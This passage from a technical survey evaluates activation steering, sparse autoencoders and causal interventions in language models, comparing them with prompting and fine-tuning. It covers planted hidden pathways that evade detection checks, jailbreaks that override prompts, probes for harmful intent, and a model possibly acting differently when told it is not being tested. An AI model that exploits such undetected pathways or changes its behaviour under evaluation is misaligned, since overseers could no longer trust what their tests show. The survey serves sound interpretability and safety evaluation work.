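
Their proposed test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), doesn't require knowing where the pathways are. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes for each answer.
2. Repeat the intervention while holding every later neuron within its usual range for the answer the model gave.
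3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

The preference is a margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the alternative. The result is

HPC = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin on ordinary prompts

with negative values counted as zero. If the margin is 5 after the intervention and 1 after clamping, and 4 is typical, HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The intervention then owes a full ordinary margin to neuron values that the model doesn't normally reach.

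Many researchers use a simpler check, measuring how far the edited activation lies from ordinary ones. The next table compares the methods by the probability that each ranks a wrong-route success above a genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers the four models and two tasks.

| Method | Pathway pushes single neurons outside their usual range | Every neuron stays within its usual range |
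|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, after moving later activations towards similar ordinary ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from ordinary activations was often worse than guessing at telling wrong-route successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to ordinary activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations was often enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer needed a larger one. A reviewer should therefore not accept closeness to ordinary activations as evidence of a natural mechanism.

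Liu and Chen acknowledge that HPC's high scores partly reflect the design of their test. Three of their four kinds of pathway push neurons outside their normal range, which is what HPC is designed to detect. The fourth kind creates an unusual combination of individually normal values, and no method detected it reliably across models.

The risk grows when researchers search for a direction by optimisation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations changes the answer. On the pronoun task, when the more detectable pathways were present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. When Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2, the share of successes that depended mainly on the planted units fell from nearly all to below 5%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

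Liu and Chen also tested the original models with nothing planted. At most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons for standard interventions, and at most 0.2% for shifts along a difference in means, the method behind most steering vectors. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from a few directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, 30% to 32% of its remaining successes looked suspicious on the verb task, and 12% to 14% on the pronoun task.

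These low figures are only partly reassuring. In tests with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successes that came through the wrong route when neurons were pushed out of range, but at most 2.6% when neurons stayed in range. The tasks were also short and simple, so the results may not extend to steering a long conversation.

### One vector with four effects

Researchers often explain steering by assuming that a direction stands for a concept and that moving further along it adds more of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this assumption on common language models and ordinary steering goals, such as making a response negative in tone. He trained a single vector v and four strengths by gradient descent. Multiplying v by each strength steered the model towards a different one of four tasks, without steering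 it towards the other three. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

A small calculation shows how one direction can do this. Suppose a later layer combines three neurons to compute

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

where x is the distance moved along the direction. At x = 1 the result is 0, at x = 2 it is 1, and from x = 3 onwards it is 0 again. The layer responds only to a band of strengths. A layer with thousands of neurons could respond to several bands in different ways.

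Hewitt trained his vectors to behave like this, so one might object that they are less natural than a difference in means. He replies that averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better. He also asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely. This seems fair, but his experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how often a researcher would come across one without looking for it. Hewitt also accepts that models may use some directions linearly. Evidence from one strength doesn't automatically apply at another, so researchers should test a vector at the strength they intend to use, and test combinations of vectors together.

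Steering vectors that point in different directions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose v steers the model towards refusal, and u is a direction that has no effect on the later layers. Then v + u and v + 10u steer the model equally well, although they may point in very different directions. It is therefore risky to infer what a vector represents from the behaviour it produces.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined whether steering vectors encode their concepts. If they do, an SAE should break each vector down into features that include the one labelled with its concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The vectors may not encode the concepts, but the SAE could also be at fault, because its feature labels are often unreliable.

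### Attaching confidence intervals to causal claims

The necessity of 0.75 could be far from the true value if it came from only a handful of prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets out a statistical method for such results. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses how to score each trial from 0 to 1. The experiment then uses a sample to estimate the average score over all those inputs and interventions.

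If the researcher fixes the number of trials n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of

estimate ± √(ln(40) / 2n)

With 100 prompts, the margin is 0.14, so the score after ablation in the refusal example lies between about 0.06 and 0.34. If we treat the intact score of 0.80 as exact, necessity lies between 0.58 and 0.92, compared with −0.07 to 0.27 for the random components. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is clear. With 20 prompts they would overlap, and the same scores would be much less convincing.

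This formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with 95% probability, contain the true average at every point in the experiment. The simple version has a margin of about 0.07 after 2,000 trials, wider than the 0.03 for the fixed design.

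A second version of the interval is much narrower when scores vary little. It is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the true average is m, at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval therefore excludes every value of m against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars and keeps the rest.

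Asiaee applied both versions to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The experiment starts from a corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's original activations, and measures

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (original score − corrupted score)

limited to values between 0 and 1. The full circuit of 13 attention heads recovered an estimated 97.2% of the behaviour. The betting method confirmed a recovery of at least 90% after 102 trials, and the simpler method needed 1,875. A core of only three heads recovered 96.4%, and the betting method confirmed at least 90% after 110 trials. The other ten heads therefore add very little on this measure.

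The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of trials. In an experiment with a small image classifier, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer and tested whether the reduced network still behaved like the original when both received the same internal swaps. The best reduced network agreed with the original on 99.0% of trials when a tenth of the remaining units were swapped at a time, but on only 68.9% when half were swapped. A paper could report either figure as the network's "fidelity".

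Researchers who test many components need to correct for the number of tests. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and if a team tests them all and reports the best, some of that head's apparent effect will usually be luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each head would need a confidence interval of about 99.97% instead of 95%.

Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate but can't establish that the score captures the mechanism. An intervention that succeeds through a hidden pathway would receive as narrow an interval as one that works through the mechanism.

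### Whether a useful intervention needs the right mechanism

Controlling a model's behaviour apparently doesn't require understanding the mechanism behind it. A system prompt can change a model's behaviour although nobody knows how the model processes it, and the first steering vectors worked with almost no mechanistic account. Liu and Chen accept that computation outside the model's normal range may be acceptable if researchers claim only to control a behaviour. Hewitt similarly urges safety practitioners to concentrate on strong evaluations and on the methods that best control and monitor models.

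A wrong explanation still matters because it leads engineers to make bad predictions about untested cases. Suppose a developer argues that a refusal vector will work against new attacks because it acts where the model computes refusal. That argument needs causal evidence about the mechanism. If the developer reports only that refusals rose on certain test requests, the reviewer needs less evidence about the mechanism, but should trust the vector only on requests and at strengths similar to those in the tests.

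A correct mechanism doesn't guarantee a good intervention. The best-known evidence comes from editing facts. This changes a model's weights, so it isn't an inference-time intervention, but it also involves finding a component and then acting on it. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", restored the original activations at one place at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" returned. The strongest effects came from MLPs in the middle layers. They then edited the weights of one such MLP and changed the fact, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored it.

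Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at many layers and comparing each edit's success with the strength of the tracing effect at that layer. They found essentially no relation, and edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little. They also tried other versions of the editing task, some closer to what tracing measures. In one version, tracing results had some relation to success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

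An edit can change a model's answer without removing "Paris" where the model retrieves it, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If one layer adds 3 units towards "Paris", an edited layer elsewhere can add 5 towards "Rome", and the model answers "Rome". Causal tracing identifies places that help the model recall a fact, but an edit can work anywhere a change can override the answer, and there may be many such places.

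Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda linked it to their work on dormant pathways, since an edit may succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for recall. In 2024 Guo, Syed and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the kind of localisation matters. They compared components chosen mainly for their effect on the output with components that look up facts about a subject. Edits that trained only the lookup components held up better when the format of the question changed, and made the old fact harder to relearn. This suggests that a mechanistic account can make an edit more robust even when the edit would work on the original question without it.

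Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An engineer might therefore understand quite well how a model recalls a fact and still have no single component to edit.

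## Comparing the intervention with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can have a real causal effect and still be a poor choice, because a sentence in the system prompt might work better. Researchers who compare steering methods only with one another can't detect this. In AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built to compare many methods, adding a difference in means scored 45% higher at steering than using an SAE feature, but prompting scored nearly four times as high as the difference in means.

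Measures used only within interpretability research can mislead in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four SAE designs on artificial data generated from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed the failure.

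### What a fair comparison needs

Every method should have access to the same labelled examples. If a steering vector comes from 144 examples, fine-tuning should use the same 144, and whoever writes the prompt should be able to read them.

Each method should get the same tuning effort. Researchers who try 14 steering strengths and one prompt are comparing a tuned method with a barely tuned one. Trying many settings also inflates the best result, so researchers should choose the setting on one group of inputs and report its score on another. If all 14 strengths have a true score of 0.50, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of the 14 will score about 0.67 on average, but only about 0.50 on new inputs.

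The same judge should score every method, ideally without knowing which method produced which reply. The judge also has to rate the quality of each reply. Otherwise a model that only repeats the word "wedding" would get the top score for steering towards weddings.

How researchers compute a steering vector also matters. If trained vectors steer better than differences in means, as Hewitt maintains, a poor result with one kind of vector doesn't show that steering fails in general. Baselines need the same care. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, recall that promising results repeatedly misled them and that the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

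### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested two of Google's instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with machine-written labels. They collected 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the half that did not.

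To test steering, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and intervened while it replied. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the best on five instructions and reported the score on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and they scored it without any such search. The tuning therefore favoured steering.

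In the detection test, each method scored texts for the presence of the concept. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts used a related word in a different sense, much as a text about savings banks would test a detector for river banks.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
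|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to include the concept, or to rate its presence | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Learns a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Learns a small correction to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer at once | 0.543 | 0.938 |
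| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | Uses the feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with selection | Uses the feature that best separates the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Finds the main direction among differences between random pairs | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Principal component | Finds the main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.105 | 0.652 |
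| Linear probe | Trains a classifier and steers along its direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make the example replies more likely | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on word frequencies | – | 0.914 |
| Integrated gradients | Attributes a classifier's output to individual tokens | – | 0.426 |
| Input × gradient | Does the same with a simpler calculation | – | 0.246 |

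Prompting's lead was larger on the larger model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 against 0.698. At layer 31 of the larger model, it scored 0.401 against prompting's 1.072.

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT, which came second overall, as fine-tuning, but it leaves the weights unchanged and edits activations while the model runs, as steering does. The ranking therefore does not simply show that fine-tuning beats steering. Training a vector by gradient descent did not guarantee good results, since it produced both ReFT-r1 and the method that came last.

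The results for detection were very different. The difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 performed best, with no significant difference between them, and the ranking of the methods changed little when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. Yet the linear probe was near the bottom for steering. Using the labelled examples to select an SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Accurate detection is therefore weak evidence that a direction will steer well.

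The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a method that counts words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute that score to statistical quirks of machine-written text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a detector could gain some accuracy by telling the two models' text apart.

### A rebuttal with better labels

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' results. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with it won't produce the concept, however well the SAE works. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested how much SAE steering would improve with better labels. Their labels were the tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports.

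For each SAE feature in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. They treated the feature as predicting a tag when that share passed a threshold, and scored the predictions with a version of F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 occurrences and features with little apparent influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths and used cross-validation to choose among them.

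On several forums, SAE steering roughly matched LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 on this model. SAEs had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

The tie with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's old score instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work with than a machine-written description, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't explain everything, since SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. This is good evidence that the old labels lowered the SAE scores, but it doesn't show how LoRA would score on the new concepts. They also say that AxBench used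 a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose one for each concept, so this can't account for the difference.

The rebuttal also measured something different from the original test. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and asked whether each method could produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with an SAE and kept the features that matched some tag well. They showed that some SAE features steer well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may find that no feature matches it. Supervised selection had not helped steering in AxBench, where the concepts were fixed, so dropping poorly matched concepts probably explains part of the gain.

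This is best treated as a test of a new method, an SAE combined with supervised selection. The main attraction of SAEs was that they needed no labels. Researchers who have thousands of tagged posts could also use them to compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1, and a reviewer would want those comparisons next. How to select features also remains unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several steering methods and tasks that taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice.

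Jørgensen and Hansen's examples help show what an AxBench score means. When they turned up a feature for alcohol, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That reply scored 1.5 out of 2. When they steered with a feature labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge scored it zero for concept inclusion. A small trial with students found no clear bias in the judge towards particular methods, although the students gave higher scores than the judge on some ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than for checking what a feature represents.

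### SAEs and single neurons on a practical task

Getting a model to mention most AxBench concepts serves no practical purpose. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published an experiment on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. The results helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to cut back its SAE research. The researchers had hoped that a probe using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

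The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent requests.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost about 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information.

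Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right ones. SAEs may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not steer it toward the real ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and better SAEs would fix only some of the problems they describe.

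SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. While inspecting the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one for question marks and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such patterns about as well using simple methods without SAEs.

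A newer proposal requires no training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual MLP neurons as detectors and steering vectors in openly available models. Each neuron is already a kind of steering vector, because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. They chose neurons based on the texts that activated them and what they contributed to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search.

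The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered about as well as trained methods. Neurons therefore suit a team that has no labelled data, or that wants a quick first attempt before collecting any. A team that already has labels would probably do better training a classifier. Matching trained methods at steering doesn't imply matching prompting, because the trained steering vectors in AxBench scored anywhere from 0.026 to 0.543.

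### Steering, prompting and both together

Developers can combine a prompt with a steering vector. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested each method alone and both together on summarising text. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and three datasets, one each of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed their steering vectors as differences in mean activations over 100 contrasting pairs of texts. The next table gives results on news articles for the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters.

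| Target | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Simple language (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering and prompting were about equal. At strength 2, steering had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment but simplified the language less than at strength 1. On larger models, the two methods were on par because prompting improved more with size.

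Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but intervention strengths above 2 damaged it substantially in every model. The models first invented facts that fitted the target, especially when the target was sentiment, and then repeated words associated with it. A comparison at one strength can therefore favour either method. Researchers should plot the effect against the loss of quality for a range of strengths and include prompting on the same plot.

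Combining steering with prompting had the strongest effect and, at moderate strengths, the best balance between control and quality. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, steering with a prompt shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Most deployed assistants already have a system prompt, so a product team mainly needs to know what a vector adds to the best prompt they can write. Comparing steering only with an unprompted model doesn't measure this.

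### When a prompt is the wrong comparison

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if researchers want to know whether a feature represents baseball, but it doesn't matter to a developer deciding how to control a model, since the training has already been done. Prompting may work poorly on a base model, which hasn't had this training, and fine-tuning then becomes the main baseline.

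Prompts are also vulnerable to users who try to override them. Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks as a weakness of both prompting and fine-tuning, and this weakness is a common argument for steering. The argument needs testing, since Quirke's comparison vector stopped working when the prompt asked for the opposite. Suppose a prompt makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 50% of those with one, while a vector makes it refuse 85% and 75%. The prompt would do better in a test without jailbreaks, but the vector would refuse more harmful requests overall if more than one in six contained a jailbreak.

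Some properties are hard to control by mentioning them in a prompt. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, telling the model "this is not a test" might well have made it more suspicious. In such cases, better comparisons are more realistic test scenarios, a random vector of the same length, and vectors for unrelated concepts. Safety training can also stop a prompt from working. In the summarisation experiments, asking the small Llama model for toxic text had almost no effect, so a team studying such text would have had reason to try steering.

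Detection methods need other baselines. Asking users whether they are hiding harmful intent is pointless, but a developer can ask a language model to classify the conversation. Keyword search and a classifier trained on the text cost less to run. A probe on activations should beat these baselines on accuracy, cost or speed. This comparison matters greatly for the misuse probes in Gemini.

### Reading a tie

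Suppose a steering vector and a prompt each make a model refuse 90% of harmful requests, with each method tested on a separate set of 200. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the vector could plausibly be up to six points better or worse than the prompt. Before concluding that the methods perform equally well, the researchers should say how large a difference would matter and run enough tests to rule out a difference of that size.

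If good evidence shows that a steering vector and a prompt work equally well, the prompt is usually the better choice. The vector needs software that can edit activations, a search for the right layer and strength, and new tests whenever the developer updates the model. A long prompt also adds computation to every request, though developers can often store and reuse much of it. If the vector takes less computation to run, its supporters should report the saving and weigh it against the work of building and testing the vector.

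The tie may still justify more research. Before their experiments, Smith and colleagues decided to count an SAE method as promising if it came close to the baseline while working in a substantially different way. Two methods that fail on different inputs can be useful together. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, flagging whatever either one catches would reduce the misses to 1%, but it would also produce more false alarms. If they miss the same requests, the second detector catches nothing new. Researchers can check this by counting the requests that both detectors miss. For steering, they can test the vector and the prompt together.

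## Measuring the intended effect across inputs and models

Any comparison between a steering vector and a prompt depends on how researchers score the behaviour. A rise in refusals from 60% to 72% could mean that the model turns down more harmful requests in conversation, or only that it picks the refusal option more often in a multiple-choice test. The rise could also be due to chance, or it could be an average of large gains on some requests and losses on others.

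### Answer choices and free text

The cheapest measure uses questions with two fixed answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Before the model writes anything, researchers compare the scores (logits) it gives to the two answer tokens:

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Let m be the log-probability of the first answer minus that of the second. If the model had to choose between the two, it would give the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The effect of steering on a question is the change in m. This can be measured without a judge and reveals small shifts, including some too small to matter. If steering raises m from −3 to −1, the probability of the first answer rises from 5% to 27%, but the second is still more likely. A rise from −0.5 to 0.5 is half as large but makes the first answer the more likely one.

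A steering vector may also favour an answer's letter instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in social situations as taboo, normal or expected. The difference-in-means vectors were built from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The letters were then reassigned in the test questions without changing the vectors. A vector that carried the meaning "expected" should have favoured whichever letter now stood for it. Averaged over four models, the vectors favoured the old letters more strongly than the letters that now carried the meanings, under all five reassignments. The effect was 4.63 with the original letters. After reassignment, it was 3.00 to 4.13 when measured by the old letters and −0.97 to 2.18 when measured by the meanings.

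The result had exceptions. Vectors followed the meaning on another dataset of moral judgements, and for one of the four models, Qwen, they did so on NormBank in a wider test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options. A reviewer can reasonably ask for this check on any multiple-choice result, since it doesn't require a new vector.

Testing on free text is closer to real use than testing on multiple-choice questions, and it can give different results. Gao and colleagues retested published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in written replies. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) produced no gain on multiple-choice questions but a clear gain in written replies.

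Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar mismatch in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the steering settings using multiple-choice questions, then had a language model rate written replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
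| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. Raj left out 12 of 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each set was still running after 4,096 tokens. A user would count an endless reply as a failure, so the table may make steering look slightly better than it is.

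### Checking the judge

People are slow and expensive judges, so most researchers use a language model to score free text. A reviewer needs to know how well its scores match people's, and raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose a judge and a person each label 90% of replies as successful. If both assigned their labels at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

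κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 90% would give κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Published agreement between people and model judges varies widely. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), three people labelled 600 steered replies as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and κ between their labels and the judge's was 0.83. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), κ between people and the judge was 0.51, and different model judges agreed with one another less, at 0.39.

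*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a small check of the AxBench judge, in which five people each rated 30 replies. The correlation was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the people and the judge. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. Random disagreement averages out over hundreds of concepts, but a bias towards one method's style of reply would not.

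How often people agree with the judge also depends on the property being rated. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), they agreed on 99% of ratings for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. They saw the judge's rating when marking whether they agreed, which probably raised the figures. Gao and colleagues ran a stronger check, in which two people scored 180 replies blind and a third settled disagreements. The replies covered every model, behaviour and steering strength, and the human scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those from a panel of three model judges. Raj did not check the judge against people, so the free-text ratings above are less certain than the multiple-choice results.

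The check should cover both steered and unsteered replies. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of refusals but also labels 10% of other replies as refusals. A true rise in refusals from 60% to 72% would then be measured as a rise from 58% to about 68%, which understates the effect. But if the judge also labels garbled text as refusal, and steering garbles some replies, the measured refusal rate could rise even when the true rate does not.

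### Choosing the layer and strength

A wide search can inflate the best score, so Raj chose the layer and strength on validation questions and kept the test questions separate. Raj tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tested nine strengths at each of nine layers around the best one. Raj also limited how much general ability the model could lose, and fixed the settings before running the final test. Across 109 chosen settings, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. A wide search therefore doesn't have to inflate the result, at least with validation sets of 68 to 300 questions, though it probably would with ten questions and a noisy judge.

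Settings from one model may not suit another. The best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2, but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Strengths are also hard to compare, because activation vectors are longer in some models and layers than in others. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. An added vector of length 5 has a relative strength of 0.1 if activations have length 50 and 0.5 if they have length 10, so it disturbs the shorter activations much more.

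### What an average hides

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, on 40 multiple-choice datasets about traits such as sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. They built vectors from 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the rest.

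For each test question, Tan and colleagues measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. An average slope of 1 could come from 100 questions with a slope of 1 each, or from 50 with a slope of 3 and 50 with a slope of −1. In the second case, steering pushes the model the wrong way on half the questions. They call such questions anti-steerable, and in several datasets almost half the questions were.

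The format of the answers explained part of the variation. The training data had equal numbers of A and B answers, and of Yes and No answers where these applied, but steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other. Which one depended on the dataset. Balancing the data is therefore not enough to remove this bias, and researchers should report results separately for each answer format.

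Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added messages that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering tended to work well with these messages on the same datasets where it worked well without them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors transferred less well when the added message changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is awkward for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

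A change of subject can weaken the effect as well. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested each vector on the other subject. In the nine cases where a vector had clearly worked on its own subject, it kept a median of 46.5% of its effect when tested on the other.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) set out to explain the variation that Tan and colleagues had found. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the datasets, using 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering lowered m on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

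Braun then tried seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. None was clearly best, and with each, between 29% and 43% of test questions moved the wrong way. The seven kinds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts are unlikely to fix it. The evidence supports this for the prompts Braun tried, but all the tests used one question format, which may have favoured vectors built from that format.

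Braun counts any fall in m, however small, as a move the wrong way. Many such falls would leave the answer unchanged, so a third of questions moving the wrong way does not mean that steering spoiled a third of the answers. A reviewer should ask for both the share of inputs that moved the wrong way and the share whose answer changed for the worse.

### Predicting reliability from the training activations

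Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences used to compute it. Each training pair gives one difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

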